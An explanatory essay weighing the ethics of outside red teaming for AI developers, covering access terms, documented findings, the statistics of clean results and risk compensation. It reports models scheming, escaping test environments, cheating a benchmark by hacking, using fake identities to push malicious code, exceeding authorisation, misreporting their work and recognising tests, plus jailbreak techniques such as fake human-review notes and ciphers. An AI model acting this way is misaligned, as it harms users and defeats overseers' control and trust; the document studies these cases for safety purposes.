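# Should safety researchers red team for AI developers? The ethical case for and against taking part

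## What do developers ask outside red teamers to do?

AI developers often ask outside researchers to attack their models and report what goes wrong, usually shortly before a release. Some of these researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of those think nobody should be building it at the present pace. A researcher with such views has to decide whether to help. If she finds a dangerous weakness, the developer may fix it before anyone gets hurt. But her work may also let the developer release the model sooner and cite an outside expert when people ask whether it is safe.

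### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that its developer learns of weaknesses before others exploit them. The practice is much older than computing. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) mention the Devil's Advocate, an office that the Catholic Church established in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. The name comes from Cold War war games in which some members of the US armed forces played the Soviet enemy, whose colour was red. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems to show how a thief could. Red teamers often attack a language model using only text. They try to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon.

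Definitions of red teaming still differ, and the differences matter to someone who distrusts the developer. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes red teaming as an attempt to make a model act in ways that violate "the developer's goal or policy", which lets the developer decide what counts as a failure. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used a broader definition that included unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticises the order for leaving open who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have and what should happen to their findings.

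Outsiders who red team often also do capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, not how safely it behaves. To test for biological weapons risk, an evaluator may use a version without safeguards and score how far it could help a novice through a laboratory procedure, while a red teamer takes a version that refuses and tries to get round the refusal. Developers' safety frameworks typically call for assessing capabilities first and safeguards second, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Many writers use "evaluation" for both exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), for example, count red teaming as an evaluation method in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

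An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, but red teaming has no such standard. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the security literature of 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses, presumably because a company that expects to be judged has more reason to withhold information.

Developers also do all these kinds of testing in-house. They bring in outsiders partly for skills they lack and partly for credibility. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that companies usually write their own tests and "grade themselves", according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

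### One engagement from start to finish

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites them, and they often have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release but got four, and it also narrowed the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

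Developers ask outside testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. These treat both the agreement's terms and the tester's own work product as confidential, and they require the company's written approval for publication. The duty of secrecy ends after two years except for trade secrets, and one excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on publicly available versions. A tester who sees something alarming in an unreleased model therefore generally cannot tell outsiders without the company's approval, unless the law requires her to.

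By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors a model it considers ready for public release, but it gives them more access when a test requires it. Before GPT-5 came out, groups working on biological and hacking risks tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That text may contain the only signs that a model is deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do.

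Red teamers attack a chatbot mostly by talking to it. Wang and colleagues note that models trained to resist a single hostile message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over many turns. Attacking an agent, a system that operates software by itself, is more like ordinary hacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. The team found two security flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which feeds the agent instructions through the material it reads, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other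 websites.

The tester reports to the developer, which decides what to fix. Testing and repair may go through several rounds before a release. The developer can reject some of the advice. When outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. The developer also decides whether to release the model; a red teamer can advise against it but cannot veto it. NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

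Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. The developer often issues a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and summarises test results, sometimes in little detail. The tester may publish a fuller account after the developer has reviewed it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Much can remain unpublished. Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, most of them by private companies, and found public examples of the harmful behaviour for only three.

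### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

Outsiders can red team under several arrangements, which give the developer very different amounts of control. In the table below, an embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside the developer with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Redaction means removing passages from a tester's report before publication, at the developer's demand.

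| Form of taking part | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | The developer, in money or in kind | The developer | Usually the developer, through the contract |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors or the developer; the developer often covers computing costs | The developer | The evaluator, after the developer's review |
| Commercial firm | The developer | The developer | Whichever side the contract favours |
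| Government institute | The state | The developer, under a voluntary agreement | The institute, for its own reports |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | The developer, which may also vet the staff | The evaluator, subject to approval or redaction |
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher or her funders | Nobody in particular; the model is already public | The researcher |

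Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies tend to reward outside red teamers with prestige, job prospects or free use of their models rather than cash. OpenAI, which enlisted more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, says it now offers compensation to all its outside assessors, regardless of the results, and that some turn it down. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free computing power.

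The embedded evaluators come from more than one row of the table. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment for its six weeks on site, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff.

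A company can give some outside evaluators more control over publication than others. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, but Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR in the highest.

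Government institutes have public money and some standing of their own, but they too have depended on a developer's consent. In 2024, Anthropic agreed to let the American and British AI safety institutes run their first joint pre-release test, on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* records, and the US institute made that public.

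Uninvited researchers are the only outside red teamers who don't need permission to start. They test models that are already public, so they come too late to influence the release. Adan and colleagues note that these researchers risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

### Three answers

Supporters of taking part argue that the developer will probably release the model no matter who tests it, so a capable researcher does some good by finding the dangerous failures first. She also learns things about unreleased systems that the public would otherwise never hear, and can sometimes pass them on.

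Those who would refuse to take part argue that red teaming gives the company a better product and a reputation for care, both of which help it keep building what the researcher fears. On this view, a tester with no say over the release still lends her name to it.

A third group would take part only on stated terms, such as enough time, real access and freedom to publish. If developers need testers the public believes, a credible threat to leave might win better terms for everyone.

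That threat may not have much force. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the balance will shift only when the law requires outside evaluation. The case for refusing gets some support from Feffer and colleagues, who think that offering red teaming as the cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They don't go as far as calling for a boycott, and instead propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after a test, including who must carry out the fixes.

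### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Developers used to ask outside red teamers mostly for short tests of nearly finished products. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded from such incidents that outside testers had been starting too late. The Hugging Face incident happened well before there was a final version to test, so even careful testing of the final version could not have caught it.

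In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in November, the same week that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents.

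Transluce says that what it got is not comparable to employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let credible groups do the work at all, but insisted that the company had not kept its word.

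Researchers who accept an invitation to red team may now see far more than before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, whereas SecureBio had four business days with Astra. But AI companies now also promote outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely "without slowing its development", in the words of a Reuters story carried by NDTV. A researcher who thinks development should slow down would therefore give companies part of their argument against slowing it by accepting.

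## What has outside testing achieved, and what can it not show?

Red teaming can benefit the public because a released model's flaws can harm everyone who uses it, as well as people who never do, such as the victims of a hacker it helps. A red teamer who finds a dangerous flaw before release and gets the developer to fix it protects all of them, even if she thinks the company shouldn't be building such models.

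A company's own staff find many flaws themselves, so the case for taking part depends on outsiders finding some that staff would miss. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly when people use them in settings that nobody planned for. Outsiders know other subjects and try other methods. Governments also have skills that an AI company will struggle to hire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the company's government testers with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Some flaws affect many companies' models, so one discovery can protect the users of all of them, although *FLARE-AI* found that whoever receives a report doesn't normally pass it on.

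Outsiders can also criticize a company's safety claims publicly. Employees can complain to their managers, but they can seldom publish their complaints and keep their jobs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts outside evaluation and whistleblower protection among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent.

We can estimate the good that one engagement does by multiplying the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw by the chance that the tester catches it when nobody else would have, and then by the chance that the developer fixes it. If those are 30%, 60% and 50%, the tester has a 9% chance of removing a flaw that would otherwise have reached the public. That is a high chance if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic. But it falls almost to zero if the developer would have found the flaw anyway or ignores the tester's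 report. There is now some evidence on both points.

### Flaws that developers fixed

The best-documented successes date from 2025. CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), spent months attacking Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and both companies then described what they had changed.

Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of its constitutional classifiers, a system designed to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse. The testers bypassed the classifiers entirely by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and split dangerous text into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and used the cipher attacks to improve detection. One universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many harmful requests, worried the company enough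 that it restructured the safeguard instead of patching it.

AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained parts of its monitoring system. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack now took sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

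OpenAI also fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI had found, within one business day. CAISI seems to have found them in the released product, though, so the testing shortened the public's exposure but did not prevent it.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, which have little reason to publicise the advice they ignored. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the tests had led to concrete security improvements, but both it and AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The testers also had help that no criminal gets. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts and let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for an attacker to reach without such help. The number of fixes therefore overstates the harm the tests prevented, though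 nobody knows by how much.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can also check a company's arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. An AI that could do research by itself might greatly speed up AI progress, or dangerous work in other sciences. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim.

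Anthropic's models had by then scored so high on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer very informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

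Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR thought the survey's title and wording might also lead staff to understate what the model could do. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had only tried to rule out full automation, when AI could speed up research dramatically even if humans still chose the direction.

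METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

The changes that followed were small. METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey answers and to add the word "modest" where it described the software improvements. METR updated its review on that assumption and still found the evidence inadequate. No release depended on the outcome, since Opus 4.6 was already public. Anthropic had also revised a report on sabotage earlier in the year while METR was reviewing it.

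Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity side. It's hard to tell whether METR's criticism contributed to that change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, hadn't requested one this time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that at minimum it should do so next time.

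As an outsider free to disagree, METR was able to tell the public in its review that a reassuring conclusion about catastrophic risk rested largely on 16 people's tick-box answers. An employee could hardly have published this in the same way. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but did not use it or ask for any redactions.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Outside testers have at least once advised a developer not to deploy the model they tested. In 2025, Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to assess an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of those in charge. Apollo put the model in fictional workplaces and gave it a goal, sometimes adding that nothing else mattered. The early version schemed more than any model Apollo had studied before. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of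 itself and tried to write self-propagating computer worms, though these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, along with a reply. It said the early version was severely prone to obeying harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a problem the company had not yet dealt with when Apollo tested it. It also said Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. Anthropic then released a later version without repeating Apollo's tests on it, because it had concluded from similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market.

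Apollo later ran the tests on the released model. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that this model schemed about half as often as the early version when Apollo did not stress the goal, but that the rate did not change significantly when Apollo did. Even the halved rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, a less capable line. Anthropic had evidently fixed part of the problem, but its staff already knew about it, so Apollo can't claim much of the credit.

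Apollo also came to doubt its own advice. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards the company planned, and it remained unsure whether it had been too cautious. It said it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. That advice would have been much closer to what Anthropic did.

Other researchers doubted this kind of test in general. In July 2025, AISI researchers criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and for lacking control conditions, which would show whether a model was merely following instructions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, complaining that the criticism lumped his work in with weaker studies. The AISI researchers had said it didn't apply to every paper. Still, a developer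 that gets an alarming report from outside testers has some reason to ask whether the test is at fault.

### The UK institute's tests of 2026

AISI's own tests in 2026 found behaviour that was harder to dismiss, because some of it extended beyond the simulation. In July it set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, and told them which systems were off limits. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the code. A human rejected the code, and investigators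 found no real harm. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's own later assessment, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

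AISI could not check that improvement before the release because Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic gave no public reason. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined again within a month and that OpenAI was also expected to hold back new models. Ticong notes that a later test can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

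AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In its own tests, a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI had found about half as much seriously misaligned behaviour in Astra as in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it described Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. But on 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

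Both results may be right, since a model can become more obedient in ordinary coding and less obedient in a hacking exercise. But someone who read only OpenAI's results would have thought that Astra had generally become better at staying within its limits. AISI gave the public a reason to doubt that, although the model was already out.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

Also on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's internal testers had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the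 model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* discusses the decision alongside AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra. The two look similar because both concern a model exceeding its authority. AISI's work may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem, but Jain's published explanation refers only to OpenAI's own tests.

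| Case | Flaw found | Flaw fixed | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in many cases | None reported |
| Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Anthropic released a later version; no delay reported |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, May 2026 | Yes, in the argument | METR expected two corrections | None; the model was already public |
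| AISI on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Yes | Anthropic tightened its controls | None reported |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Not known | None reported |
| OpenAI's own staff on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Not known | OpenAI stopped the release |

All the outside testers in the table found something and often got it fixed, but there is no public evidence that their findings delayed or stopped a release. The one release that a developer stopped followed tests by its own staff. A defender of taking part could reply that such influence would rarely be visible, because a company that postpones a launch for two weeks after a private warning has no reason to announce it, and its own testers may be stricter because they know outsiders will look next. The defender may well be right, but a researcher who agrees to red team in the hope of stopping a dangerous model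 has no public evidence that this works. There is better evidence that she could improve safeguards.

### Why a clean result proves little

Testers often find nothing, and the developer can then tell the public that independent experts tested the model and found no dangerous flaw. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a flaw was before the test and how good the test is at catching it.

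Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and her test would catch such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the flaw, and her test would catch 18 of them and miss 12. The other 70 would also pass, assuming the test never raises a false alarm. So 82 models would pass, and 12 of those, or about 15%, would be dangerous. A clean result is useful because it halves her estimate of the risk, but the remaining risk is still high.

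With a weaker test, a clean result is even weaker evidence of safety. If the test catches the flaw only 30% of the time, it finds 9 of the 30 dangerous models and misses 21. Of the 91 models that pass, 21 are dangerous, or about 23%, which is not far below the 30% she started with. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test catches it, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). To bring 30% down to 5%, she would need a test that catches about 88% of such flaws, and to bring it down to 1%, one that catches about 98%.

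A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each catch 60% of flaws would together miss only 16%, and a model that passed both would have about a 6% chance of being dangerous. But if the second test has the same blind spot as the first, it misses the same 12 models, and the chance stays at 15%, even if more testers with that blind spot approve the model.

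Nobody knows the catch rate of a real test, because that would require counting the flaws that testers missed. But there are good reasons to think it is often low. One is that testers can have too little time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, less than evaluators consider necessary. Even a well-resourced institute has to limit its tests. In tests of May 2026, AISI let models use at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on each task. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI had used up to 100 million in other experiments. AISI thought the models would do better with more tokens. If a model fails a hacking task under such a limit, a criminal who lets it use more tokens may still get it to succeed.

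The same tests showed how quickly a result can go out of date. A month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version, which in 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. If AISI had tested only the older version, it could truthfully have reported that Mythos couldn't complete that attack.

Testers also miss flaws when they see only part of the system. Apollo tested Opus 4 knowing little about its training or safeguards, whereas Anthropic gave the government testers it worked with in 2025 unprotected versions of its models, internal documents and the live scores its classifiers assigned to each attack. These testers could first work out an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic says this deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. A tester with only the finished product might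 have found nothing and reported in good faith that the safeguards held.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because longer tests don't solve it. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a model could copy itself over the system due to replace it. Some models checked the replacement's files, saw that they were far too small to hold an AI and concluded that the scenario was implausible. Others noticed that the date made no sense, so Apollo had to generate a believable one for each scenario. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts of its own tests on Opus 4 and found only 5 in which the model might have remarked on the artificial setting, although Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 18. The company was somewhat reassured that the remarks were rare and nearly always came after the model had already shown how it would behave, but searching for remarks can't detect a model that recognises a test without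 saying so.

That was in 2025. By September 2026, according to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam was warning that evaluators were losing the ability to see how models behave when they think nobody is watching. OpenAI's system card for Astra also lists awareness of evaluation as a limitation of its alignment results. If a model recognises half of all tests and behaves well in those, a test that would otherwise catch 60% of flaws catches only 30%, and the remaining risk rises from 15% to 23%. The tester could not tell from her results that this had happened.

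Anthropic and AISI now face that difficulty with the Mythos models. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they can detect when they are being tested. Better training would make users safer, but models that behave well only when they detect a test could be as dangerous as Mythos 5 outside testing.

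Clean results can still, taken together, provide some evidence of safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that results hold outside a test's specific settings. But he also thought there was now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. Actual use can provide evidence too. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating dangerous research partly because the public had been using it for months without incident, but no tester can have that kind of evidence before a release.

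## Can red teaming make matters worse?

A tester can find real flaws, see the developer fix them, and still leave the public worse off. The fixes may improve the product and so help fund the next model. A developer with a safer model may also take risks it would otherwise have avoided. The tester's involvement may reassure regulators who had good reason to worry, and the test itself may hurt someone. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Tests hurt outsiders several times in 2026, but the idea that safety work leads developers to take more risk rests mostly on economic theory.

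### Fixes that help sell the product

When CAISI showed OpenAI how an attacker could take over a ChatGPT Agent session, it protected the agent's users, but it presumably also made the agent easier to sell, because customers don't want an agent that a stranger can hijack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, acknowledges in a footnote that safety is an aspect of performance. It also gives the example of having models reason in text before they answer, which improves their work and lets people oversee them by reading the text.

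*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that pursuing safety can sometimes hasten the dangers of AI, because a researcher trying to raise a model's safety score may end up raising its general abilities. It advised researchers to ask whether their work improves safety more than capabilities, and more cautious researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, follow a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the single component along which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on this score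 also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that the more capable models tended to behave worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
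| Fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 40% as low. The first three safety benchmarks in the table are far above that, so they largely measure general ability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The other three measured something other than general ability. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a 20% correlation with accuracy and another had 95.5%.

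Those models are now old, and newer studies give a more complicated picture. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. The official R-Judge score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. But when the researchers counted only how often a model labelled harmless records as safe, the correlation was 16%. This second correlation had been 85% when they had tested just nine models. Correlations from so few models can evidently change a lot as more are added, which is also a reason not to put too much weight on the exact figures from Ren and colleagues.

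*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covered far more models, 192 in all, and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate things, which it called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on two leading tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −67% and −77%. Much of what red teamers report about chatbots is harmful requests that the model should have refused. If the developer responds by making the model stricter, the product may become more irritating by refusing more harmless requests, and the red teaming would then help the developer's business only a little or even hurt it.

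These studies show that more capable models do better on some safety benchmarks. A critic of red teaming would have to show the reverse, that fixing safety flaws makes models more capable or speeds up the next generation. None of the studies tested this, so they can't settle whether red teaming makes matters worse.

Informed people disagree about whether it can. For *Anonymous advice*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and 11 answered. One pointed out that aligning a language model makes it more useful but doesn't much improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which is the kind of advance people usually fear. The same expert thought that a single project not aimed at capabilities probably has a very small effect compared with the many projects that are. Another thought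 that nobody has a plan for surviving very advanced AI, and that no decent person should make AI companies look highly profitable. On that view, even an otherwise harmless improvement to a chatbot does damage if it attracts investors.

The first expert seems closer to the truth about most red teaming. A company that learns how its model leaked instructions for a weapon gains little from fixing the problem except a lower chance of disaster and scandal. The worry is stronger for testers who work on agent reliability, because an agent that stays within its instructions is worth more to nearly every customer. It's also stronger for capability evaluators. They have to get the best performance they can out of a model, and if they find a better way to do that, the developer may learn it from their reports.

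### Spending safety on speed

When an activity becomes safer, people may take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the car safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets save lives, but perhaps fewer than they would if people's behaviour stayed the same.

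AI developers have rivals, which gives them a reason to compensate that most cyclists lack. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI. The web app lets users explore an economic model of competing companies, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how it works.

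Each company in the model decides how much performance to aim for. At any given state of knowledge, more performance means less safety. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make AI safer and tell everyone. If the companies kept performance where it was, all their systems would become safer. But each company can now reach higher performance at the risk it accepted before, and it has to worry that its rivals will do so. Competition can therefore push them all to raise performance until their systems are as risky as they were before the discovery.

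Companies that are already getting nearly all the performance they can have little room to speed up in response to a safety improvement, so risk falls. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that hold back somewhat out of caution can still speed up, and a small safety improvement may encourage them to do so. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk can even rise in the model, but only under two restrictive assumptions that it considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

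Even a developer without rivals can compensate, as a simple calculation shows. Let *s* be the speed at which the developer moves ahead and *k* its knowledge of safety, and suppose that the risk of disaster is *s*²/*k*. Doubling the speed then quadruples the risk, and doubling the knowledge halves the risk if speed stays the same. If *s* is 2 and *k* is 100, the risk is 4%. Outside testers then teach the developer enough to double *k* to 200.

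The effect on risk depends on how the developer's gain grows with speed. Suppose the developer chooses the speed *s* that maximises its gain minus a loss of *cs*²/*k*, which is the risk, *s*²/*k*, multiplied by *c*, a measure of how much it minds a disaster. If the gain is logarithmic, *a* ln *s*, every doubling of speed is worth the same to the developer. It speeds up until a little more speed would add as much loss as gain, which happens when *a*/*s* = 2*cs*/*k*, or *s*² = *ak*/2*c*. The risk is then *a*/2*c*, which doesn't depend on safety knowledge, *k*, so the testers' work has made the developer faster without reducing the risk.

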